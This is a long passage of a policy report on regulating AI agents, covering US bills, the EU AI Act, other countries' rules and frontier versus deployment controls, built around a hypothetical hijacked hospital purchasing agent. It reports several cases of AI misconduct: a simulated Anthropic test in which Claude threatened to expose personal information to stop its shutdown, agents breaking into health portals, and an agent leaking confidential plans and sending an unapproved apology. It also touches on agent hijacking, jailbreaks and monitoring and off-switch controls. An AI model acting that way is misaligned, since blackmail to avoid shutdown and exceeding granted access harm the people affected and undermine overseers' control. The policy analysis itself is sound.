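Senator Mark Warner's bill would require registration, but for a narrower group of agents. He released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill applies to "custodial user agents", which people authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers.

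Under the June draft, the process would work as follows:

1. The company offering the agent registers with the FTC, possibly by vouching for its own compliance.
2. The agent can then use a special interface that each large platform must provide on fair and non-discriminatory terms.
3. The FTC, or an independent certifier that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
4. A platform that rejects an agent on security grounds must explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the company time to fix the problem. The company can appeal.
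5. The FTC can strike a company off the register for breaking the act's duties.

The draft requires registration before access but doesn't clearly require the evaluation to be done by then, so an agent could work inside people's accounts for months before anyone outside the company had checked it. The draft also treats a person who runs their own agent as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register too.

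The duties resemble those of a trustee. An agent may not benefit itself at its user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or use personal data for advertising. It must keep records of its actions as it works. Users can't waive these protections. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees the aim as stopping platforms from deploying double agents, such as a shopping assistant that serves the shop. She compares the access rules with a 1968 decision that made telephone monopolies accept other companies' equipment on their networks. But she warns that the EU has found similar rules hard to enforce against Apple and Meta, and that keeping an agent faithful to its user is a very hard technical problem.

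The enforcement clauses might not hold a provider liable for a single disaster. The duties formally fall on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and the draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". One ruinous purchase by an agent from an otherwise careful provider might therefore not be attributed to the provider. When a violation does count, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that harmed 10,000 people could become very expensive.

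Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies other gaps. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, or when an agent can legally bind its user. It also doesn't address the many agents that bypass the special interface by controlling an ordinary web browser and look like the user. Adding an interface to every large platform could also give attackers another way in.

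None of this would help the hospital much, because its glove suppliers are far too small to count as large platforms and the right to appoint an agent appears under a heading about individuals. A heading in the June draft mentions nonprofit organisations, but the clause below it extends the FTC's authority only to telecommunications carriers. Congress would need to fix that clause for the law to bind a nonprofit hospital that ran its own agent.

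Warner also wrote to the Treasury to ask how banks should supervise vendors of AI agents and who pays when an agent makes a mistake or falls for a fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

### Bills aimed at model developers

Most other federal proposals deal with the model provider. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have duties that depend on their size, and the largest would need assessments by organisations the under secretary licenses.

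The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

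An attack that used the purchasing agent to cancel blood deliveries nationwide might reach that threshold, but the order would go to the model provider and would cut off far more than the faulty agent. The Medicare breach in Australia would fall well below the threshold. However, the act's separate definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control over a frontier model, with no minimum harm.

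Other bills would give related jobs to different departments:

- Warner's **Secure A.I. Development Act** would make developers register frontier models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of $100,000 a day or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.
- The **AI Kill Switch Act**, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow or shut down dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation. Companies would also have to preserve evidence for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.
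- The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would place compulsory model tests in the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
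- A bipartisan **transparency bill** would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported.
- The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act**, which Warner introduced with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim before the midterm elections, is part of what PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes as a push for stronger federal oversight.

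Congress couldn't simply pass all of these together, because Homeland Security's kill switch would conflict with the FRONTIER Act. The Act would make its own procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a developer's frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure.

### What changes in January 2027

In December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and Trahan was considering advancing a rewritten version without Obernolte. The act and the other pending bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

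Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This gives them the committee chairs and the power to subpoena companies. Passing a law is harder, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. In September, Trump dismissed AI executives' calls to slow down and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

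Bills with Republican sponsors, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, therefore have an advantage, though they may have had to be weak to win that support. Committee jurisdictions in Congress also overlap. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A new House caucus with more than two dozen members plans to help Congress respond quickly to AI incidents.

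### One agency or many

One argument for a single AI agency is that the same model may run a hospital's purchasing, a bank's payments and a utility's maintenance, so one hijacking method may work on all three. If a different regulator investigates each case, none may see the common cause. People who can test agents well are also scarce, and a dozen agencies would each have too few of them. A single agency could also supervise the vendor, which no sector regulator now does.

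The case for sector regulators is that judging harm requires knowledge of the industry. Only someone who knows hospitals, for example, can say which cancellations need a doctor's approval. Bank and grid regulators already have inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with the organisations they oversee. A new agency would have to hire staff, write rules and probably defend them in court before it could enforce them. If it misjudged a risk or grew too close to the AI companies, every industry would suffer.

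Congress could give each regulator the work it does best. A central body would test models and widely sold agents, collect incident reports and supervise vendors, while sector regulators would decide what an agent may do in a hospital or a bank. CAISI is the obvious starting point for the central body. An earlier and broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have written CAISI into law and had it certify auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies tell less to an agency that can punish them, so enforcement would be better placed in another part of the Commerce Department.

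### Federal pre-emption and state law

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have pre-empted state laws for three years. President Trump had already tried to discourage state AI laws in December 2025 with an executive order under which states could lose federal funds. Schatz and five other senators responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the order.

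The best argument for pre-emption is that a developer releases one model to the whole country. Training a separate version for each state would be impractical, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Fifty sets of reporting forms would also take up safety staff's time without making anyone safer. The White House warned in March that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

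Defenders of state law reply that states have acted while Congress has not. California and New York have frontier-model laws, and if a federal law had overridden them before replacing their protections, nobody would have had the duties they impose. Schatz argues that states should not be penalised for protecting the public in the meantime. States can also try different approaches and drop the ones that fail. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states add to it.

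The FRONTIER Act suggests a workable division of authority over agents. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how deployers and users put AI systems to work. For example, California could require a hospital to keep its agent's payment account separate, but couldn't require the model provider to undergo a new kind of audit.

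The division is less clear for the vendor. The bill defines a developer as a company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, and excludes a company that only deploys one. A vendor that writes a scaffold around a hosted model is probably not a developer. But if the vendor fine-tunes the model on hospital orders, it is arguably training a model, and a state might lose the power to make the vendor report incidents.

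The ban on new reporting duties could also keep states from learning about incidents they should know of. If a developer's research agent broke into a state's health portal, as happened in Australia, the state could not rely on a new law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. Its ordinary data-breach law would still apply, but might not help if the agent had taken no personal data. Trahan's planned rewrite would override only state laws weaker than federal law, so it would remove this problem if it treated a duty to warn the victim as stricter. Developers would then face some differences between states, but warning a system's owner that an agent has entered it is a small burden compared with retraining a model.

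## Rules in the European Union and other countries

While Congress debates which AI companies to regulate, the European Union already has a law, the AI Act, that sets duties for model providers, system providers and deployers. It entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, and to systems whose output is used there. If the hospital group were in Spain, the Act would cover the hospital, an American vendor and an American model provider. It does not cover agents that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

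The EU AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one behind the hospital's purchasing agent.

### Whether the purchasing agent counts as an AI system

The Act does not define an AI agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent that reads prices and decides what to order fits this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which together make it an AI system.

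Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. By May 2026 the Commission had updated its published answers to confirm that the Act fully covers agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). Those answers don't bind the courts, but the Act's application to the purchasing agent is fairly clear.

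### Whether it is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affects its safety. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and critical infrastructure.

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under either annex. Purchasing software is not a medical device. The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components for digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospital supplies. The essential-services entry covers systems that decide who qualifies for public healthcare or which emergency patients to treat first. The Act's strictest rules might therefore not apply to an agent that could cancel blood orders at 200 hospital groups, even though they apply to one that sorts job applications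 at a single clinic.

In the European Union, a system's risk classification depends on what the provider intends it to do, not on which accounts it can reach. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that under the draft, having a person approve each decision does not lower a system's risk classification. The draft also treats connected agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent rank patients by urgency and another order their implants.

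A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because customers can use it for almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the draft treats such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

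The hospital could also change the agent's classification by using it for a new purpose. If a manager asked the purchasing agent to rank nurses by how many gloves they waste, the hospital would take on the legal duties of a system provider, because evaluating workers is an Annex III use. The vendor would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the product for high-risk use. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises companies to review the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data, tools or affected users change. That is sensible, but in one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses.

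### What each company owes, and to whom

| Party | Main duties for the agent as sold | Extra duties if it became high-risk | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Information for vendors; if the model poses systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | None; its duties depend on the model | The Commission's AI Office |
| **System provider** | Design the agent so that people know when they are dealing with AI | Risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity, registration and incident reports | National market surveillance authority |
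| **Deployer** | Support staff in learning how to use AI | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the agent, suspend it if it becomes dangerous | National market surveillance authority |

The model provider has the most demanding duties if its model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Most large providers meet these binding duties by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had not.

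The code requires providers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Providers must test models with tools and scaffolds as well as with simple questions. They must also divide responsibility for risk among staff who oversee it, own it, monitor it and check the others' work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for this. With clear internal responsibility for risk, OpenAI might have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

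The vendor's duty to disclose AI is narrow. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* explains that providers must design systems to inform people who interact with them directly. If the agent emails a supplier's sales manager, she must be told that she is dealing with software. But an agent that only fills in the supplier's web form interacts with no person, and the supplier may never find out that it was used.

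The duties take effect on different dates:

- **2 August 2025:** providers of new general-purpose models had to start meeting their duties.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to fine those providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to disclose AI also took effect.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties will apply to Annex III uses.
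- **2 August 2028:** they will apply to products under Annex I.

In July 2026 the EU pushed back the last two dates, delaying the Annex III duties by 16 months and the Annex I duties by a year, largely because technical standards were not ready. A hospital that had its agent rank nurses would not owe the duties in the table's third column until December 2027.

### Who enforces the Act

Because different companies made the model and the agent, a failure could involve both the AI Office, which would examine the model, and Spain's market surveillance authority, which would examine the agent. If the hospital had instead bought an agent from the model provider, the AI Office would be responsible for both. This division could slow the response to an attack on hospitals in several countries, since each national authority would see only part of it.

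Both kinds of regulator have strong powers. National authorities can demand documents, inspect premises, take a system off the market and sometimes obtain source code. They can also evaluate a system that endangers health even if it is not high-risk, so Spain could act against the purchasing agent if its cancellations threatened patients. But the Act would not require the vendor to report those cancellations, because it requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems.

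Staffing is a more practical limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the whole AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and note that METR employs 30 people mainly to study the risks of frontier agents. They also estimate that the office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

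By late November 2026, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). How it responds to their answers will be an early sign of whether it can use its new powers on agents.

### Five problems with applying the Act to agents

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act handles performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They assume the agent is high-risk and uses a systemic-risk model, so that the most duties apply. The purchasing agent would be subject to fewer protections than those they criticise.

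The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is fairly easy to measure for software that reads X-rays, because a scan usually has a right answer. It is harder to define for a purchasing agent, which may have to choose between the cheapest gloves and the fastest delivery. Robustness fits agents better, since it concerns how a system behaves when conditions change. But the Act links robustness mainly to technical faults and backup systems, and an agent with no technical fault can still pursue its goal by unacceptable means. In a simulated test by Anthropic, for example, Claude found emails about a plan to shut it down and threatened to reveal personal information unless the plan was cancelled.

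The Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance", which describes agent hijacking well. The same article also lists specific attacks that these systems must withstand. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that the list reflects older threats such as poisoned training data and omits hijacking, but the general requirement makes this gap smaller than the paper suggests. A more serious weakness is that the hospital, which grants the agent its permissions, has no duty to anticipate new kinds of misuse.

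Privacy rules are hard to apply to agents that carry information from one task to another. A data-protection assessment works best when a company knows in advance what data it will use and why. The purchasing agent might learn a patient's name from an order for an implant and later include it in an email to a different supplier. In 2025, a start-up's agent similarly disclosed confidential acquisition plans to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

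Equity is about who benefits from agents and whether agents treat people fairly. The Act's provisions on wider access are mostly voluntary. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights before deploying them, and must update the assessment when circumstances change. But an agent can start treating people differently without anyone noticing. Equity matters less for security than the other four problems.

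The Act comes closest to regulating an agent's actions in its rules on human oversight. High-risk systems need a stop button or similar control that halts them "in a safe state". An agent that has cancelled one order but not yet placed its replacement may have no safe state to stop in. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but does not require deployers to put them into practice.

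That last criticism is slightly overstated, because deployers must use high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions required an employee to approve every payment over €5,000, a hospital that switched off the approval step would be violating them. The protection would still depend on how carefully the provider wrote its instructions, and a provider competing for customers may prefer to keep them short.

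### Three lessons, and a reply

From these problems Gardhouse and colleagues draw three lessons for lawmakers anywhere.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn against building rules around separate models and systems. Such rules don't account for differences in permissions between two hospitals that use the same agent. They suggest that rules should focus more on an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, partly through contract, liability and financial law.

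Gardhouse and colleagues call the second lesson the "many-hands problem". Under the Act, the vendor and the hospital are supposed to manage risks using information from the model provider, which may give them only general warnings. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body collect the information that companies already report. This would help investigators spot the same attack in several countries, but it would not help a hospital that needs an answer from its vendor right away.

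Their third lesson is that regulators receive most of their information before a product goes on sale and check it only intermittently afterwards. An agent may gain a new tool the following week, so an accurate report can soon become misleading.

The EU AI Act arguably already covers agents through general duties that don't depend on a particular technology. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes the Act as technology-neutral and reports the Commission's view that the existing definitions are sufficient. The code of practice requires developers to consider how a model behaves as part of an agent and to keep monitoring it after release. Lawmakers also had good reason to leave most business software alone, because small companies might not use agents at all if every agent that bought office supplies needed a full risk-management system.

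The reply correctly says that agents fall within the Act, and the code places real obligations on model providers. But the reply doesn't show that anyone must limit what the purchasing agent can do. The code concerns large-scale risks and binds only the model provider, while the vendor and the hospital decide the agent's payment limit. The Commission could narrow this gap without a new law, because it can add uses to Annex III within the eight existing areas. For example, it might add agents that can cancel essential medical supplies but not those that buy stationery.

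Other EU laws also help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that apply alongside the AI Act, including the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the revised Product Liability Directive. NIS2 requires larger hospitals to manage cyber risks from their suppliers and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The liability directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. Only individuals can claim under it, so a patient injured by a defective agent could claim, but a glove supplier that lost its order database could not.

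### Scoring six sets of rules

The EU is not alone in regulating models more closely than actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book released as a preprint in October, compare six sets of rules. They divide an AI system into eight layers, from the data it learns from to the feedback it produces, and score how well each set of rules reaches each layer:

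- **0** means that no provision reaches the layer.
- **1** means that provisions reach it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance.
- **2** means that a general duty reaches it.
- **3** means that a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

The pattern is clearest in four of the eight layers. The "agent" layer covers how people delegate authority to an agent, and the "action" layer covers what the agent then does with its tools.

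| Rules | Source data | Model | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| China's AI rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| India's data-protection law | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US federal and state law | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| NIST's risk framework | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **2.3** | **2.3** | **0.3** | **0.8** |

None of the six requires authorisation for each consequential action. The EU scores 1 for actions because of the stop button and the deployer's general duties.

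Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical diagnostic system at an Indian clinic with no doctor on duty. The system reads chest X-rays and can order follow-up tests itself. It might find a note that the patient refuses further testing and order a test anyway. The company could have complied with every rule that applied to it, yet those rules would not have prevented the mistake or produced a record of why it happened.

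The researchers acknowledge that the scores are their own reading of the law, and another lawyer might score some cells differently. They also depart from their own scale. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it should never score above 1, but they give it a 3 for models. If both voluntary instruments were capped at 1, the mean for models would fall from 2.3 to 1.8, and the means for agents and actions would not change. Giving the EU a 2 for actions, because deployers have a general duty to monitor high-risk systems, would raise the mean for actions only to 1.0. The finding about actions is therefore fairly robust, though the method is not precise enough to justify decimals.

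The comparison also leaves out much of the ordinary law on hospital purchases, such as contract and procurement law. The same book finds that financial rules reach further than general AI laws, because regulators already controlled lending and trading decisions before software made them. This supports having sector regulators decide what agents may do.

### Australia, the UK, Singapore, China and India

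Australia is moving towards binding rules, but the mandatory safety standards it announced after the Medicare breach are for frontier developers. They would do less to help a hospital whose own agent had too many permissions. The main Australian source on that problem is the voluntary guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its foreign partners.

The UK has no general AI law. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles are not legally binding, but regulators can still enforce existing laws. If the purchasing agent leaked patients' data, the Information Commissioner could investigate and fine those responsible. The medicines regulator could act only if the agent counted as a medical device, and an agent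 that buys gloves does not.

This approach can adapt to agents without a new statute, but as in the United States, no regulator routinely inspects the vendor. The AI Security Institute has the skill to test the vendor's agent but cannot order the vendor to change it.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deploying it, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. A hospital that followed this guidance would probably set a payment limit and give the agent its own identity. The framework addresses what an agent can do, which the EU's binding Act does not, but compliance is voluntary. A Singaporean hospital group could make the framework's advice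 binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract.

China has binding rules for each type of AI that has become popular. Darapaneni and colleagues trace them from a 2022 requirement to register certain recommendation algorithms to a 2025 requirement to label AI-generated content. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public. That rule could cover a chatbot for patients, but probably not an agent used only by hospital staff.

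These rules give the Chinese government considerable power over what models produce, partly because it wants to control political content. They deal less with an agent's permissions. A national safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists agents as a risk but is not a law, and Darapaneni and colleagues found no binding rule that implements it for agents.

India has deliberately avoided a general AI law. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and sector regulators and propose a national database of AI incidents. The database would help officials learn from agents' mistakes but would not prevent them.

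### What governments need to do together

National rules become harder to apply when an agent's owner, developer and victim are in different countries. Suppose the Spanish hospital uses an Irish vendor's agent, built on an American model, and the agent breaks into a glove supplier's server in Malaysia. Malaysian law protects the server, but the people who can explain and stop the agent are outside Malaysia.

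The vendor should first warn the supplier directly, and each government should have a contact point that can pass on an urgent message at any hour. Regulators' usual channels are too slow. An EU authority might learn about the incident from a company's report weeks later, and would have no routine duty to tell a Malaysian business.

Investigators also need the logs before someone deletes them. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty whose parties include the United States, Australia and most EU countries, has a network of contacts who can help preserve computer evidence around the clock. But the hacking offences it covers require intent, and an agent may break into a system without anyone having intended it. Governments could agree to preserve logs after any serious intrusion by an agent and decide later whether it was a crime. Countries outside the treaty would need a similar arrangement.

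Stopping the agent also requires cooperation. Malaysia can block it from the supplier's server, but only the vendor, the hospital or the model provider can keep it from moving to another target. Governments could agree on who may request an emergency suspension and how quickly a company must respond. The request should include evidence and expire after a few days unless a court or regulator in the company's country confirms it. Otherwise, a government might use a supposed emergency to shut out a foreign competitor or silence a critic's agent.

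Common technical standards would make this easier. If an identifier issued in Spain could be verified in Malaysia, the supplier would know whom to call. Shared tests for hijacking would save the vendor from repeating similar tests in every country, though each government would still decide what result is good enough for a hospital.

Uuk reports that the EU is considering a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections are over. A broad deal would have to settle disputes over whether to license powerful models and how much to slow their development. A narrower agreement to warn victims and preserve logs would not have to settle them. China, the United States and the EU have very different AI laws, but each has hospital systems and government websites that a foreign company's agent could enter by mistake.

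## Frontier controls and deployment rules compared

Governments could agree to warn each other about intrusions by AI agents, whatever else they regulate. But legislators and regulators have limited time and staff, so they have to decide how much to devote to the few companies that train frontier models and how much to the many that deploy agents. Four approaches are common: control frontier development first, govern use and strengthen defences, regulate the large developers as organisations, or combine several kinds of control.

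### Control the frontier first

The case for starting with frontier controls is largely practical. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten US firms that build the most advanced systems. Regulators can also see the chips and electricity these firms need. A government that delays a safe model can allow its release a month later, but it can't recall a dangerous open-weight model once it has been released.

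Supporters also see chips as an advantage over rivals. In June, Feith (2026) of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee that China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that its quality is lower. He noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. But DeepSeek still released a strong open-weight model far more cheaply than its US competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. A shortage of chips slows a company down but also gives it a reason to use them more efficiently. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern after a 2007 US export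 rule. Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

Stout concludes that export controls buy time at best. That time can still be valuable if defenders use it. For example, if a foreign intelligence service gets a powerful hacking model a year later, hospitals have another year to secure their networks. Chip controls may also become harder to apply. Ansari warns that they depend on only a few companies making advanced chips, and that this may change before researchers work out how to build better controls into the hardware.

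The US government tried a more drastic control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not determine users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to Lawfare. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

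The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. The release gave users of the withdrawn models an alternative that Anthropic could not switch off, though not necessarily one as capable. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) reports that the order lasted 18 days and notes that the government had intervened in models already on the market. If the hospital's vendor had built its purchasing agent on one of the withdrawn models, the agent would have stopped working even though nobody suspected the hospital of anything.

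### Govern use and strengthen defences

The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nuclear non-proliferation. It argues that adversaries will probably get enough computing power eventually, so governments should worry more about whether organisations can secure and monitor the systems they deploy.

Stout, writing on the center's blog, bases a policy on this, arguing that companies that provide access to models are often the "least-cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. His main example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which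 might look like ordinary use. Anthropic can compare payments, proxy servers and questions across all the accounts, while a regulator sees none of this.

The same case exposes a weakness in the argument, because the laboratories collected 16 million exchanges even though Anthropic was in the best position to stop the copying. Stout would leave model providers exposed to competition from open-weight models, so that poor security hurts them and they have a reason to improve it. This incentive works when the provider loses business. It is much weaker when a criminal uses a hosted model to attack a hospital, because the hospital bears most of the loss. In such cases, the incentive would have to come from a legal duty or liability.

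Stout also regards open-weight models as part of the defence. Billions of devices need protection, and few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a frontier model. A free model running locally could look for fraudulent emails or review logs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason. Free tools would help hospitals with small budgets, but someone would still have to install them and act on their warnings.

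### Regulate the large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier rules on the company instead of the model or its use. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Drug regulation, by contrast, can focus on each product because a medicine that has left the factory rarely changes.

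One advantage of deployment rules is that a company can't escape them by making a smaller model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the training threshold that California was then considering. They also warn against rules that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, because such rules give developers a reason not to look for one.

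Company-wide rules can also cover incidents inside AI developers, such as the Medicare breach. A rule that covered all of OpenAI's activities would apply whether or not the agent counted as "deployed".

But such rules would not apply to the hospital or its vendor, neither of which spends close to $1 billion on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be necessary. They also acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, a problem for which they "do not have any very good answer". Ball joined OpenAI after co-writing the proposal, according to Stout, and OpenAI is one of the companies it would cover.

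### Combine several kinds of control

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that controls on models become less effective as capability comes from other sources. They cite a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, that used extra inference to perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Restricted data can also add capability. For example, an intelligence agency could make an ordinary model far more dangerous than any pre-release test had suggested by giving it a secret list of software flaws.

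They would therefore add controls on companies, cloud services, the systems built from models, and what people delegate to agents. They would also make society more resilient. For example, laboratories that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that governments should concentrate on the base model because it still limits what any scaffold or amount of inference can achieve. They agree that the model matters, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if only frontier models can do the very worst. The second objection is that new kinds of control would spread scarce resources too thinly. They reply that waiting until model controls have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared.

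The second reply justifies research and preparation, but a regulator with 36 staff still has to choose what to do this year, and Goemans and colleagues don't rank their proposals. Nine of the 11 people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if governments placed more duties on companies other than model developers. Goemans and colleagues are nevertheless candid about the limits of each proposal, including the legal and commercial obstacles to monitoring cloud customers.

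### Ansari's 20 controls on inference

Rules on use depend partly on what model providers and cloud hosts can do while an agent is running. Ansari sorts 20 possible mechanisms into three groups:

- **Monitoring** (six mechanisms) produces evidence, such as how many tokens a request used and which account sent it.
- **Verification** (seven) helps others trust that evidence, for example through a cryptographic signature on an agent's tool calls.
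- **Enforcement** (seven) restricts what happens, through output filters, isolated environments, limits on the number of requests and off-switches.

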